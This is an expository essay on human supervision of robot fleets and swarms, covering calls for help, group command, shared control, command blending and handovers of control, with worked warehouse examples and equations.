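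An uncertain robot can first ask its teammates to choose their actions again in a different order. If it is still uncertain after a set number of attempts, it calls a person, who picks one of the remaining actions or halts the operation. In five test cases with three robots, changing the order once resolved the uncertainty in two.

In simulated household tasks with up to 15 robots and a target of 90% correct plans, 94.6% of plans were correct and the robots asked for help with 4.4% of decisions. With a target of 95%, they asked for help with 8.1%. Ten robots that take ten steps each make 100 decisions, so even a 4.4% rate would mean four or five requests for help in one plan. The rate also depends heavily on the language model. At the 90% target, it was 25% with Llama 2-7b, a much smaller model than the GPT-3.5 used for the main results.

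### Two recent systems

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots while the robots learn laboratory tasks. The teleoperator stays in one place, wears a virtual reality headset, and steers whichever robot needs help. Learning to do this well can take weeks or months, so the teleoperator has no other duties. The floor operator walks among the robots, resets their equipment, and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs the teleoperator. The robot then drops its planned movements and waits for the teleoperator's controls to connect.

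A program can also trigger the takeover. It learns from images of normal operation and images taken when the floor operator pressed the key, so the robots gradually learn from someone who knows their weaknesses when to call for help. But the floor operator still watches all twelve robots, so the teleoperator is the only one who works just when called.

After each round, software cuts up the recordings of what the robots did by themselves and keeps the parts in which a robot made progress or recovered from an error. It discards idle time and the errors themselves, because a policy trained on the errors would learn to make a mistake and then correct it. The table shows the results after two rounds, or one for the stirrer.

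| Task | Human recovery demonstrations | Success rate before and after | Completed per hour before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 443 | 20% → 80% | 10 → 42 |
| Load a microplate reader | 302 | 30% → 90% | 13 → 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 652 | 35% → 95% | 14 → 37 |
| Set up a magnetic stirrer | 230 | 55% → 90% | 66 → 112 |

In the last round of each task, Zhai and colleagues also trained a policy from the same starting point but without the recordings of the robots working unaided. Its success rate was between 60% and 70%. Both policies used the same human demonstrations, so the difference in success rate came from reusing those recordings.

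Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as improvement per unit of labour and time, but their main results count demonstrations, not hours. The counts do not show whether the robots needed fewer takeovers as they improved, as the argument from learning predicts. With two people for twelve robots, each person had six, which is within the range of four to six that Crandall and Cummings had already found best for a person attending to simulated robots in turn. Their operators, however, had no laboratory equipment to reset.

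*Learning while Deploying* takes the reuse of robots' own experience further. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that performed eight tasks, including restocking groceries, making cocktails and brewing tea. Engineers first train the policy on existing data. The robots then work by themselves, people step in when they choose to, and a central computer learns from all of it and sends out updated versions. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a robot gets a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A second network learns to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and training moves the policy towards

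$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the original policy and $\lambda$ controls how far the new one may depart from it. If the original policy was equally likely to use either of two grips, and their values are 0.8 and 0.3, then with $\lambda = 0.25$ the new policy will favour the better grip by about 7 to 1. The robots can learn this without anyone demonstrating the grip.

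The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world operation. Those hours are the robots' operating time, not the time people spent intervening. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies fleets of up to 96 robots that learn from shared experience without additional human demonstrations. If such methods work well, interventions will matter less as training data, but people will still need to free robots that get stuck.

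### What a call should contain

If an alert reads only "cart 4 stopped", the supervisor has to find out everything else herself. She may not have looked at cart 4 for an hour, so she knows less about it than someone who visits each cart every few minutes. The alert therefore has to include what has happened to the cart since she last looked.

The cart's call for help should begin with pictures of the scene now and of the moments before the cart stopped. HELP sends the teleoperator a live view from the robot's cameras. The call should also give the cart's job and what it has already tried, or the teleoperator may tell it to repeat something that failed. In S-ATLAS, the person receives the task, the history of the robots' choices and the candidate actions that remain. KnowNo turns the remaining candidates into a question in plain language. If they include "an option not listed here", the person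 can supply her own action, which helps when every suggestion is bad.

She can use deadlines to decide which call to answer first. Fleet-DAgger's proposed ranking does not include them, so a robot with ten seconds left can rank below one that can wait all day. Hoque and colleagues mention an earlier method that ranks mobile robots by the estimated time until they must stop. Cart 4's call might have a deadline of 90 seconds, when the next cart will arrive behind it.

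When it calls, the robot should also tell the person what it will do if nobody answers. The humanoids may have to put the shelf down, which takes time and floor space. A robot should not default to its most probable action, because it called when that action was not certain enough, and the guarantee assumes that a person will choose. Otherwise, a busy supervisor would approve doubtful actions by not answering. The problem is smaller for S-ATLAS because it finishes the whole plan before any robot moves, so a late answer only delays the start.

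### Robots that are wrong but do not call

Supervision by exception can miss errors that a robot makes with high confidence. If cart 3 misclassifies a glass door as an open passage, its policy may still have high confidence, and nobody will get a call. A supervisor has a better chance of catching this error on regular visits.

KnowNo partly addresses this problem. It does not assume that the model's confidence is correct, and its guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain answer letters, but it still reached the target success rate because KnowNo called for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model. A badly calibrated robot therefore calls more often. But a target of 80% allows the correct action to be missing from the options KnowNo keeps in up to 20% of situations. If several wrong actions remain,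 the robot calls the supervisor, who can halt it, but if only one remains, the robot carries it out without calling.

Other safeguards, such as Fleet-DAgger's separate risk estimate and HELP's floor operator, do not rely on the policy's own confidence. I think the floor operator is the more telling example, because HELP is a recent system for supervising many robots and its designers still chose to keep a person watching them. How often robots fail without calling for help, and whether people notice anyway, are questions about monitoring in general.

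Another objection to Fleet-DAgger is that its assumptions don't fit real fleets. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that they assume all robots have the same sensors and movements, supervisors are interchangeable and understand every situation perfectly, and a person can switch between robots without delay.

The fleet learns less from each call if its robots are not identical. Nguyen and colleagues point out that learned policies are often tied to a particular body, so steering a cart round a pallet teaches a humanoid very little. Our warehouse would need one policy for the carts and another for the humanoids, and with only two humanoids the second would improve slowly. The tasks can differ, since *Learning while Deploying* used one policy for eight of them. However, Zhai and colleagues warn that training on new data from one setting can make a policy worse in others, and they mix in older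 data to prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that unsafe knowledge can spread through a whole fleet; in our warehouse, one careless intervention could teach every cart the same unsafe shortcut.

The simulations make short interventions look better than they are because they assume that a supervisor is fully effective as soon as she switches to a robot. The best minimum intervention in the simulations was five time steps, but a real supervisor first has to work out what has happened. She could make up for this by staying longer with each robot, but the simulated fleets did worse with long interventions because other robots were waiting. A good call for help shortens the time she needs to catch up, but it may not remove the difficulty of switching on demand, which Lewis and colleagues suspected was harder for people than switching by choice.

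Fleet-DAgger also assumes that robots are independent and do not coordinate. Three carts stuck behind one pallet would therefore send three calls about the same problem, and an answer that suits the first cart may send it into the path of the second. The supervisor could handle this better with one call and one order covering all three carts.

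## One person commands the group as a whole

In group command, the supervisor normally gives one order to the whole group, like the one for the three stuck carts. She says what she wants, and software divides the work among the robots and keeps them out of each other's way. If one order can move many robots, her effort doesn't have to grow with their number.

An order to the whole group also remains valid if a robot breaks down or ten more arrive. The person giving it can focus on information the software may lack, such as a customer's change of mind. Some robots can only be commanded as a group. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) concerns robots for uses such as drug delivery. These robots are too small to carry much computing power, and they all receive the same signal, so a person has to steer them together.

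### How effort grows with the number of robots

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "command complexity" for how a person's effort grows with the number of robots, $n$. Computer scientists similarly describe an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem.

If the supervisor instructs independent robots one at a time, her effort is $O(n)$, so twice as many robots take twice as much work. Fan-out applies to this case. If she outlines an area on a map and the robots divide the search among themselves, her effort is $O(1)$, so it stays the same however many robots there are. If the robots depend on each other and she has to manage the dependencies herself, for example when two robots push the corners of one box, her effort grows faster than $n$.

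Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to instruct one drone and one minute to give an order to the whole group. Instructing the drones individually would take 20 minutes for forty drones and 40 minutes for eighty, while the group order would still take one minute. If she also had to check every pair of drones for conflicting routes, there would be 780 pairs for forty drones and 3,160 for eighty.

In an online game by Becker and colleagues, the player's effort stayed constant as robots were added in one task and grew in another. In the first task, players used a single shared command to move up to 500 simulated robots, which pushed an object through a maze. Players were fastest with about 130 robots, and larger swarms remained controllable. In the second, players had to put each of one to ten robots in its own place, and the time rose roughly in line with the number of robots. The game recorded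 only completed attempts, so the results leave out players who gave up.

Effort stays constant only while every robot can manage without individual help. If giving the order takes time $a$, a fraction $p$ of the robots need a person, and each of those takes time $t$, the total is

$$E(n) = a + p\,n\,t$$

Suppose an order to the whole swarm takes one minute, and one drone in 20 then needs two minutes of individual help. Supervising 40 drones takes 5 minutes, and supervising 400 takes 41. The operator's effort again grows with $n$, though more slowly than before. Dividing the swarm has a similar effect, because each part needs its own order.

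Designers therefore have to automate the decisions that the supervisor would otherwise have to make for each robot. Software must select the robots for a job, prevent collisions, and replace drones whose batteries run low. Kolling and colleagues put human-swarm systems at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale of automation, where the machine acts before it informs the person.

### Four ways to steer a swarm

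Kolling and colleagues classify the ways of steering a swarm by what the person changes.

The operator can choose a prepared tactic, such as "spread out" when the drones reach a field and "gather" when they have finished. Each tactic runs by itself until the operator chooses another, so this method suits robots that can work for a long time without correction.

The operator can set a parameter that all the robots share. For example, raising the preferred distance between drones from 5 metres to 15 spreads the group over a wider area. In one simulated system, the operator could set how readily drones accepted her suggestions about where to find targets. Designers usually fix such parameters in advance, and the survey found hardly any tests of people changing them during a mission.

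The operator can guide a few leaders and let the other robots follow, for instance by steering one drone through a gateway. In a small study, people who steered a leader found radiation sources significantly better than a fully autonomous swarm did. The other robots can recognise the leader and copy its heading, or treat it as an ordinary neighbour and follow the average movement of the robots near them. Copying generally gave people better control, but averaging worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors. Continuous steering takes more training and attention than choosing a tactic.

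Finally, she can place virtual markers in the environment. A marker at a damaged stairwell could turn back any robot that comes near. Unlike an ordinary command, it also affects robots that arrive later. In simulation, operators controlled up to 50,000 robots with virtual pheromones, markers that fade like the scent trails of ants.

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) found in *Human Swarm Interaction* that untrained people did better at a foraging task when they chose the robots' behaviours directly than when they placed markers that triggered the same behaviours. The method of control also changed how often people used each behaviour. Markers may have been harder because people also had to decide where to put them.

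Later reviews have not settled which method suits which job. *A review of human swarm interaction*, by Jan Carlo Barca, also describes four control methods and calls for more research on swarms of swarms and on poor communications. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, by Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023), reviewed 55 articles on people and drone swarms and found very little guidance for designers.

### Forty drones and four buildings

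*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner et al., 2023) describes RISE, a military system that lets an operator command robots by sketching on a map. One operator used it to command 174 air and ground robots at once in the DARPA OFFSET field test. Suppose the supervisor has a similar system and wants forty drones to survey four buildings.

She draws an outline around each building and adds a symbol that selects the "overhead scan" tactic. For each scan she sets the height and asks for ten drones, without picking which ones. She also marks a recovery point where drones should land when their batteries are low.

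The software divides each outline into smaller regions and creates a job for each one. It announces the jobs by radio, and the drones bid for them. In RISE, a bid depends on the drone's distance from the job, its battery, its health and a few other factors. A simple version could add the distance in hundreds of metres to the fraction of the battery already used, with the lowest total winning:

$$\text{bid} = \frac{d}{100} + (1 - b)$$

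Drone 12 is 60 metres away with 80% of its charge, so it bids $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$. Drone 31 is 40 metres away but has 25% of its charge, so it bids $0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15$. A central program compares the bids and gives the job to Drone 12, the lower bidder. Taranta and colleagues preferred this to having the robots assign jobs among themselves because it made clear which robots would take which jobs and reduced radio traffic.

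Next, a path planner finds a route for drone 12 on a grid map that includes known buildings and no-go areas. If some trees are missing from the map, the supervisor can draw a no-go area around them. The drone follows the route but uses its camera to avoid obstacles that are not on the map. When its battery falls below a set level, it flies to the recovery point, and another drone has to take over any unfinished work.

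The supervisor has drawn nine marks: four outlines, four symbols and one recovery point. She would draw the same nine for eighty drones, but she would need seventeen for eight buildings. Her effort now depends on the number of places she wants to survey and hardly at all on the number of drones.

RISE also showed the limits of this approach. Most job failures occurred because robots could not locate themselves or navigate accurately. Other robots then had to take on those jobs, or the commander had to rethink the plan. Robots stood idle when hardware faults or missing automation left the operator with no useful group order to give. A second person, the health engineer, monitored individual robots and fixed their problems remotely. The operator's effort stayed nearly constant partly because the health engineer did this work, which grows with $n$.

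### Predicting what local rules will produce

RISE has a central program that turns an order into explicit jobs, so the operator can know roughly what will happen. In many swarms, each robot follows local rules instead, responding only to its own state and to what is nearby. A typical flocking rule combines three tendencies:

$$v_i = w_s s_i + w_a a_i + w_c c_i$$

Here $v_i$ is robot $i$'s target velocity, $s_i$ points away from neighbours that are too close, $a_i$ matches the neighbours' velocity, and $c_i$ points towards the middle of the neighbours. The weights $w_s$, $w_a$ and $w_c$ set the strength of each tendency.

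The rule is simple, but its results are hard to predict because each robot's movement changes what its neighbours do next. If a flock of drones splits in half to pass a tall chimney and the two halves drift out of sensing range, they may never rejoin, because each drone responds only to its neighbours. Under one well-known set of rules, a swarm may circle in a ring or fly in parallel, depending on the parameters and the robots' starting positions.

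People can learn to predict some of this. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people saw a simulated swarm among obstacles and chose whether it should disperse or gather to cover as much ground as possible. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 80% after 50 trials.

Timing adds to the difficulty. Delaying an order can improve a swarm's performance, an effect that Sycara (2016) calls neglect benevolence.

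Researchers have tried several displays to help the operator. One showed the swarm's predicted position, which reduced the harm from communication delays in a search task. In a foraging task, people who saw only the swarm's centre and average direction did about as well as people who saw every robot's position.

Becker and colleagues found that a summary could even be better than showing every robot. Their players steered 100 robots using one of four displays. Those who saw only the average position and an ellipse showing the spread finished fastest, followed by those who saw the average alone, those who saw every robot, and those who saw an outline around the swarm. Test players found it overwhelming to follow 100 robots. But the same push moved all the robots, and none had a separate job, so the position of any one robot mattered little.

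A density map shows where robots are concentrated without drawing each one. In a study by Steane and colleagues, 100 people compared such a map with separate dots for 50 drones. The map did better on usability and acceptance, but those measures don't establish whether it helps people make better decisions.

### Reaching a single robot

The summaries that make a swarm easier to steer also hide individual failures. If one robot out of 100 gets stuck 50 metres behind the others, the average position moves by only half a metre. An outline around the swarm would reveal the stuck robot, but the test players disliked the outline because a single straggler stretches it so far that the rest of the swarm becomes hard to locate.

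In the building survey, a drone could hover in the right place with a dirty camera, leaving part of a roof unchecked. People could easily miss this hidden failure because the group's movement would look normal. Steane and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to judge a swarm by its physical characteristics rather than its performance.

Supporters of group command respond by proposing mixed granularity, in which the operator usually commands the whole group but can also single out one robot. RISE lets the operator circle specific robots on the map, or open one robot's camera view and the status of its parts. It also colours the map by how recently a robot's camera covered each area, so the operator could notice a gap before knowing which robot caused it. But the colouring shows only where cameras pointed, so it would not reveal the dirty lens.

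In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel and Pinciroli (2019) tested the idea with 14 two-person teams and eight real robots. Each team had to build a simple structure by having the robots carry two objects into place. Participants used a tablet app that overlaid virtual copies of the objects and robots on the camera image. Dragging an object's copy to a new position made a group of robots carry the object there, and dragging a robot's copy moved only that robot.

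Every team worked under two conditions. In the first, mixed control, both people could use all the commands and divide the work as they liked. In the second, one person could only move objects and had to bring them near the target, while the other could only move individual robots and had to finish the placement.

The median time was 7.93 minutes with mixed control and 10.63 minutes with fixed roles. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.109$) and, with only 14 teams, may be due to chance. Participants' preference was clearer. Of the 28 participants, 25 favoured mixed control, and they also reported more trust in their partners and the robots. Fixed roles left the person moving objects with much less to do, whereas mixed control balanced the work, and whoever finished first often helped the other.

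This supports mixed granularity less strongly than it seems to, because the fixed roles both limited each person's commands and stopped people from helping each other. Patel and Pinciroli identify the forced roles as the only significant difference, since people given all the commands still preferred object control for transport and robot control for placement. The study also did not test whether people found failed robots sooner, and eight robots in the same room are much easier to check than forty drones behind four buildings.

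Correcting one robot directly can also disrupt the others. In the tablet system, when a person moves a robot that belongs to a team, its teammates stop and wait until it arrives.

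## People and robots share control

In shared control, the person's commands and the robots' own commands take effect together. The aim is for software to keep adjusting the teammates' movements while the person steers, so that the teammates do not have to stop.

People and robots are often good at different things at the same moment. When six drones search a damaged building, for example, their supervisor may realise that someone could be lying under a heap of blankets, while the drones measure the distances between one another many times a second. A designer who assigns all the flying in advance to either the supervisor or the drones loses one of these abilities. Franchi, Secchi and colleagues (2012), in *Shared control*, accept that full autonomy often suits routine drone missions, but argue that complex and unpredictable ones, such as search and rescue, need people to supervise or partly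 control the group. Jiang and Arkin (2015) point out that disaster work tires first responders and leads them to make more mistakes with their robots. They recommend that people and robots take over from each other according to their skills.

Musić and Hirche note that if the robots already know the goal, constant commands from a person will not necessarily improve the robots' performance. They suggest letting the person join when needed and leave when they wish.

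### Who acts now, and who may change that

Four terms for this kind of partnership are easy to confuse. They differ in who acts now and who may change that.

| Arrangement | Who acts now | Who may change that |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | The person and the robot together | Nobody if their shares are fixed; otherwise the person or the software |
| Traded control | The person or the robot, in turns | Whoever the handover rule names |
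| Adjustable autonomy | Whoever the current level of autonomy assigns | Usually the person |
| Mixed initiative | Either or both | Both |

The supervisor and cart 4's software trade control if she drives the cart round a pallet and then hands it back to the software. With adjustable autonomy, she could change the cart's setting from "ask before every detour" to "detour freely". Under mixed initiative, the cart could also propose or make that change.

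Writers use "mixed-initiative," "shared autonomy" and "shared control" inconsistently. Musić and Hirche call control "mixed-initiative" when it combines human and robot commands for the same task. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) uses "shared autonomy" for designs in which the robot adapts its own level of autonomy. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) treats "shared control" and "shared autonomy" as interchangeable.

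### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average of the two commands:

$$u = a\,h + (1-a)\,r$$

Here $h$ is the person's command, $r$ is the robot's own command, $u$ is what the robot does, and $a$ is the person's share, from 0 to 1. If her command is 1 metre per second, the software's is 0.6, and $a$ is 0.5, the cart moves at 0.8 metres per second. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that traded control is the special case in which $a$ is always 0 or 1. Designers can also use a different share for each kind of movement, so that the person mostly sets the direction and the software mostly sets the speed.

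To choose a useful $r$, the software needs to know where the person wants to go. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes that some people find it hard or impossible to state a goal, for example when they control the robot with brain signals. The software then has to infer the goal from their commands.

Blending remains common. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024 and found that 32 used blending. But a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe.

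Suppose a pallet lies on an open stretch of floor, 2 metres ahead of cart 4. The pallet is 1.2 metres wide and the cart 0.6, so the cart must move at least 0.9 metres to one side before it gets there. The supervisor steers left and the software steers right. With forward speed first and leftward speed second, in metres per second, the commands are

$$h = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad r = (0.8,\ -0.6)$$

Either command alone is safe, because the cart would move 1.5 metres sideways in the 2.5 seconds it takes to draw level with the pallet. With $a = 0.5$, the blend is $(0.8,\ 0)$, and the cart drives straight into the pallet. In general, the cart moves $1.5(2a-1)$ metres sideways, so it hits the pallet for any $a$ between 0.2 and 0.8.

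Averaging fails here because the safe commands form two separate groups with unsafe commands between them. If every speed from 0 to 1 metre per second were safe, the average of any two would be too.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proposes comparing whole routes by their probability. In simplified form, each pair of routes gets the score

$$\text{score}(h,r) = \psi(h,r)\; p(h)\; p(r)$$

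where $p(h)$ is the probability that the person intends route $h$, $p(r)$ is the software's probability for route $r$ given the obstacles, and $\psi$ is larger when the two routes agree. Suppose the supervisor's movements suggest left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, while the software gives left 0.4 and right 0.6. Let $\psi$ be 1 for the same route and 0.1 for different ones. Left for both scores $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, right for both scores 0.06, and her left with the software's right scores 0.054. The cart goes left. It won't go straight on, because the software gives that route a probability of almost zero.

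Trautman shows that linear blending is a special case of this approach, and that it requires the person and the software each to have only one most likely route. He also proves that blending is generally worse on a combined measure of agreement, safety and efficiency. The proof doesn't provide a way to estimate the person's intentions, which is the hard part in practice.

A simpler remedy is a collision guard that ignores unsafe human commands. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives the example of an inattentive driver who looks up, wrongly thinks her automated car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. A guard prevents the accident. But when the same car has to merge into heavy traffic, its software finds no route safe enough, so the guard overrides the driver and the car never moves. These examples assume the software is right about the danger. If the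 driver jerked the wheel because she saw a child the sensors had missed, ignoring her could be fatal.

### Steering a formation

A person can't blend her commands with those of forty drones one by one, so designers let her steer the group's overall motion while the robots keep formation and avoid collisions. Musić and Hirche call this complementary control because the person and the robots have different jobs, whereas in overlapping control they work on the same one.

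The robots' adjustments should not undo the person's steering. Musić and Hirche describe a method that prevents this with

$$\dot q = J^{+}\dot x_s + (I - J^{+}J)\,\psi$$

Here $\dot q$ contains the velocities of all the robots, $\dot x_s$ is the velocity the person wants for the group's centre, and $\psi$ now stands for the movements the robots' software computes. $J$ describes how the centre moves when the robots move, $J^+$ spreads the person's command across the robots, and the bracket removes any part of $\psi$ that would shift the centre.

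Suppose two carts travel in single file and the supervisor sets their midpoint moving at 0.5 metres per second. To widen the gap, the software sends a command to slow the rear cart by 0.4. The formula slows the rear cart to 0.3 and speeds up the front cart to 0.7. The gap still grows at 0.4 metres per second, and the midpoint still moves at 0.5.

The same formula is dangerous if the front cart has to slow for an obstacle. The software commands the cart to slow from 0.5 to 0.1 metres per second, but the formula slows it only to 0.3 and speeds up the cart behind it to 0.7. Musić and Hirche describe a method in which the person's commands take priority over obstacle avoidance whenever the two conflict, but they object that this fixed order does not suit unpredictable events. Giving priority to avoidance is safer, but the supervisor's steering may then have little effect near obstacles.

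Franchi and colleagues tested formation control with a group of quadrotors (four-rotor drones). The operators used haptic devices, handles that push back against the hand. According to Musić and Hirche, a person could steer either the centre of the group or a single drone. When the formation met obstacles, the operator's commands and the drones' obstacle avoidance together made it rotate and pass them. The group also split and rejoined several times.

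A group of drones can become unstable when it splits and rejoins. Each pair of neighbouring drones behaves as if connected by a spring. If two drones separate and later reconnect at a greater distance, their virtual spring holds more energy, which could make the group shake. The controller therefore tracks a store of energy, called a tank, and uses it to supply the energy needed to stretch the spring.

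*Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025) adapts formation control to drones whose cameras see only part of their surroundings. The group must stay connected, so the software tracks $\lambda_2$, which is calculated from the links between the drones. $\lambda_2$ is above zero only if every drone can reach every other, directly or through other drones. For three drones with links of equal strength, $\lambda_2$ is 3 if all are linked to each other, 1 if they form a chain, and 0 if one is cut off. Real links weaken with distance, so $\lambda_2$ falls gradually and the software can pull the drones together before a link breaks. The operator feels this pull through the handle.

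Bernard developed three ways to steer a group of drones. The operator can fly one drone while the others follow, pull several drones towards a virtual point, or move, rotate and resize the whole formation. Twenty people tried them in simulation, with and without force feedback about connections. When people flew one drone, the feedback significantly shortened the task. When they used the virtual point, it made them feel more effective but did not significantly change the time. When they controlled the whole formation, it made control more intuitive and increased the area explored. The study used a different scenario for each method, so it supports force feedback but can't show which method is best.

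### The effect of delay

Delay makes the person's part of a shared command out of date. Suppose the supervisor steers cart 4 left at the pallet, but her command arrives one second after the camera image she was responding to. By then the cart has rolled 0.8 metres straight ahead. In the 1.5 seconds left before it reaches the pallet, it moves 0.9 metres sideways and just clears it. With any longer delay, a command that was safe when she gave it would cause a collision.

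Delay can also make the cart swing from side to side, because the person keeps correcting an error that the cart has already corrected. If $x$ is the cart's distance from its intended line, $k$ is how strongly she corrects it, and $\tau$ is the delay, a simple model is

$$\dot x(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

With $k = 2$ per second, the cart starts to overshoot the line when the delay exceeds about 0.18 seconds. Above about 0.79 seconds, each swing is larger than the last. If the cart's software corrects the same error without delay, the model becomes

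$$\dot x(t) = -k\,[\,a\,x(t-\tau) + (1-a)\,x(t)\,]$$

If $a$ is below 0.5, the swings die out however long the delay is. This is an advantage of shared control only when the person and the software are aiming for the same line. If they disagree about which side of the pallet to take, a smaller $a$ doesn't make the average safe.

With longer delays, the person should give instructions that stay valid for longer. A path drawn around a pallet, for example, is still useful a few seconds later unless the pallet has moved. Engineers developed supervisory control partly to handle long delays, such as those in controlling robots in space. *HI-GVF* (2025) describes a system for robot teams in which people specify desired paths or areas, for example on a touch screen, and software combines these with the robots' own plans.

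### Humanoids that keep their own balance

When a person directs a teleoperated humanoid to reach for a shelf, its onboard software still has to keep it upright. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a walking humanoid must keep its zero-moment point, the point where the ground's support acts, inside an area that changes with each step.

Averaging her request with the software's command would be risky. Suppose that the zero-moment point can be at most 12 centimetres in front of the ankle, and that the software would like it at 6. A reach that would put the point at 14 gives an average of 10, which is safe, but a reach that would put it at 20 gives 13, and the robot tips over. Hagenow and colleagues describe methods that instead filter the person's input, changing it as little as possible while keeping the robot stable:

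$$u = \arg\min_{v \in S} \lVert v - h \rVert^2$$

$S$ is the set of safe commands, and the robot carries out the one closest to $h$, the supervisor's command. In both cases the filter moves the point to 12 centimetres and no further. At the pallet, a filter would leave the supervisor's left turn unchanged because it was already safe. A filter depends on the software's estimate of $S$, so the robot can still fall if the software classifies a wet floor as dry.

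For our two humanoids with the shelf, the supervisor should ideally steer the shelf and let the robots find their own footing. Nguyen and colleagues describe a controller called decMHT that could make this possible. Each robot receives the same command for the object's motion and balances using its own sensors, without messages from the others. They trained the controller with two humanoids, and it worked with up to ten in simulation and also ran on two real ones. However, it needs an outside source for the object's state, and nobody has established how network delays affect it. In another experiment, two small humanoids carrying a stretcher matched their steps to within about 5 milliseconds but still drifted out of position and fell after an average of 15.5 seconds, so synchronised steps alone are not enough.

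### Robots that ask for advice

In 1999, Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur proposed collaborative control, in which a robot asks a person questions as it would ask a colleague. The robot can adapt the number and detail of its questions to the person's expertise. A cart whose path is blocked might ask whether to go left or right. It weighs the answer against its own information and follows the answer if it seems useful. Otherwise, or if no answer arrives, the cart continues with its own plan.

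A KnowNo robot, by contrast, relies on the person to choose when several actions remain. Collaborative control suits questions the cart can answer acceptably by itself, such as which of two clear aisles to take. If the cart can't determine whether a person is lying in the aisle, it shouldn't carry on just because the supervisor is busy.

Fong and colleagues first used the method with one wheeled robot, and Fong later applied it to one person working with several robots on surveillance and reconnaissance. A supervisor of eight robots can answer the questions where her advice matters most and leave the rest. But complicated jobs produce many questions, and the designer has to anticipate each kind. Language models could reduce the need to anticipate them by letting people correct a plan in their own words. The method is also hard to test because a robot's behavior depends on who answered and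 when, so engineers may struggle to reproduce a failure.

### Who should switch control

The person may know something that the robot's sensors can't detect, which is a reason to let her decide when control changes. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) does this for tasks such as fitting a gear onto a shaft. A person watches the robot work, takes over with a hand controller if the gear sticks, and hands control back when she judges that the robot can continue. This works for one robot, but a supervisor with eight can't watch them all that closely.

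Her decision to take over also depends on her trust in the robot. Musić and Hirche describe a model in which a person relies on automation when her trust in it, $T$, is greater than her confidence in her own control. Without its random term, trust changes by

$$T(n) = (1-s)\,T(n-1) + s\,d(n)$$

where $d(n)$ is how well she expects the automation to do and $s$ is how much weight she gives to that new judgement. Suppose her trust is 0.8, her confidence in herself stays at 0.6, and $s$ is 0.2. If two failures each make her expect nothing from the cart, her trust falls to 0.64 and then to 0.51, so she takes over after the second. She might be wrong to do so, for instance if the same wet floor would make her skid too.

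The robot may detect a technical problem before the person does. Hagenow and colleagues mention a system that returns control to the person as the robot's visual measurements get worse. This makes sense if the person has another view of the scene, but someone who relies on the same camera as the robot would have to take over when the view is poorest.

Experiments have not settled who should decide. *Teams* describes a study in which one person managed different kinds of robots on a construction task under four autonomy arrangements, including two forms of sliding autonomy, where the level of autonomy can change during the work. It found clear trade-offs between speed, quality and the person's workload. This supports flexible control, but the best arrangement depends on the job's priorities. Musić and Hirche also cite evidence from drone control that letting people choose the level of autonomy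 reduces the penalty of switching.

Most other evidence comes from small studies of single robots. Of the 195 papers in Hagenow and colleagues' review, only 12 used traded control and 10 dealt with control of several robots. Forty-one papers had fewer than two participants, and the others typically had about ten. In 2017, Musić and Hirche knew of no human-robot team that reassigned jobs between people and robots as conditions changed. The case for doing so with a fleet still rests more on the argument that people and robots have complementary skills than on fleet experiments.

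### Losing track of who is in charge

The most serious practical objection is that people may not know who is in control. Suppose a cart returns to automatic control when the joystick has been still for ten seconds. The supervisor stops to study a camera image, thinking the cart will wait, and it drives off. If she makes the opposite mistake and thinks the cart is driving itself, it is left standing in an aisle. Eight robots that can each be under manual, shared or automatic control have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible combinations of control modes.

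Blending adds to the confusion because there may be no clear handover. If the supervisor pushes the joystick left and the cart goes straight, she can't tell whether the software overruled her or the steering failed. Blending also makes it harder to work out who was responsible for an accident.

Musić and Hirche say that an interface should show when the level of autonomy changes and what the automation will do next. Hagenow and colleagues recommend showing the robot's plan and telling the person when the robot is about to take or return control. They cite work in which force feedback signalled the level of autonomy and improved people's experience. But most of the experiments they reviewed lasted less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about whether people still notice such signals after weeks of use.

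Designers can also require the person and the robot to agree before control changes hands. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a scheme in which one side proposes a handover and it takes effect only if the other consents. This prevents surprise takeovers, but a busy supervisor can't consent for eight robots at once. In another scheme, the person and the software negotiate and give way over time.

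## An AI coordinator stands between the person and the robots

The supervisor can deal with a single software coordinator that directs all eight robots, instead of agreeing every handover with them herself. She tells it, "Get the shelf to bay 12 by four o'clock and keep the orders moving." The coordinator decides which robot does what, settles conflicts between robots and reports on the whole team. She steps in when the coordinator meets a problem it can't settle or when she disagrees with what it's doing.

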